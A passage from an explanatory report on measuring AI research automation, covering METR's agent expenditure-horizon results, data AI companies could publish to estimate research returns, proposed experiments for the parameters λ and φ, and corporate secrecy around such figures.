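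The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The highest was just over 1 percent of the estimated $250,000 of human effort in the whole project. This fits the apple-picking model well. But METR started the agents from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so few easy gains were left. The agents might have done much better on the original 45-minute version.

The test also leaves out newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and people working with agents. According to Infobae, AI helps Anthropic mainly by assisting its researchers and contributes less through fully autonomous work. A low expenditure horizon is therefore compatible with AI having a large effect on a company's research. It is much stronger evidence that a company cannot yet replace its researchers by spending more on agents.

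### Data that companies could publish

AI companies already have most of the data needed to estimate r directly. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like companies to release. The table groups the most useful items by what each would show.

| Data | What they would show |
|---|---|
| Training compute and capability of models since 2024, at several sizes | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
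| Yearly research spending on staff, experiments, AI agents and data, with changes in prices | Growth of research effort |
| Progress of teams that receive random amounts of staff and compute | λ, and how well staff and compute replace each other |
| Productivity of researchers who receive more or less capable models at random | The effect of better AI on research |
| The share of technical advances that AI systems produce | AI's direct contribution |

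The first two rows would be enough to calculate r when growth is steady. The fourth row would help test whether each extra index point raises research effort by the 15 percent that a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Companies may find it too expensive to assign staff and compute at random. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected 1.1 times as much progress from either change alone but 1.8 times as much from both, λ would be about 0.85, and neither input could easily replace the other. The answers would still be opinions, so they would have the same weakness as the productivity surveys.

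None of these items measures φ directly. To estimate it, a company could keep one team's staff, compute and AI tools fixed for two years while the rest of its research continued. If the company's algorithms became ten times as efficient and the team's yearly percentage gains fell by half, 1 − φ would be about 0.3 and φ about 0.7. One team's luck could easily distort the result, so the company would need several such teams.

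In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose other measures that companies could track, including how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people. They think it would be relatively easy to collect data on headcount, the distribution of compute and the share of the budget spent on computing.

Secrecy is the larger obstacle. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. These totals would hide differences between companies but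 would be enough to estimate r for the whole industry.
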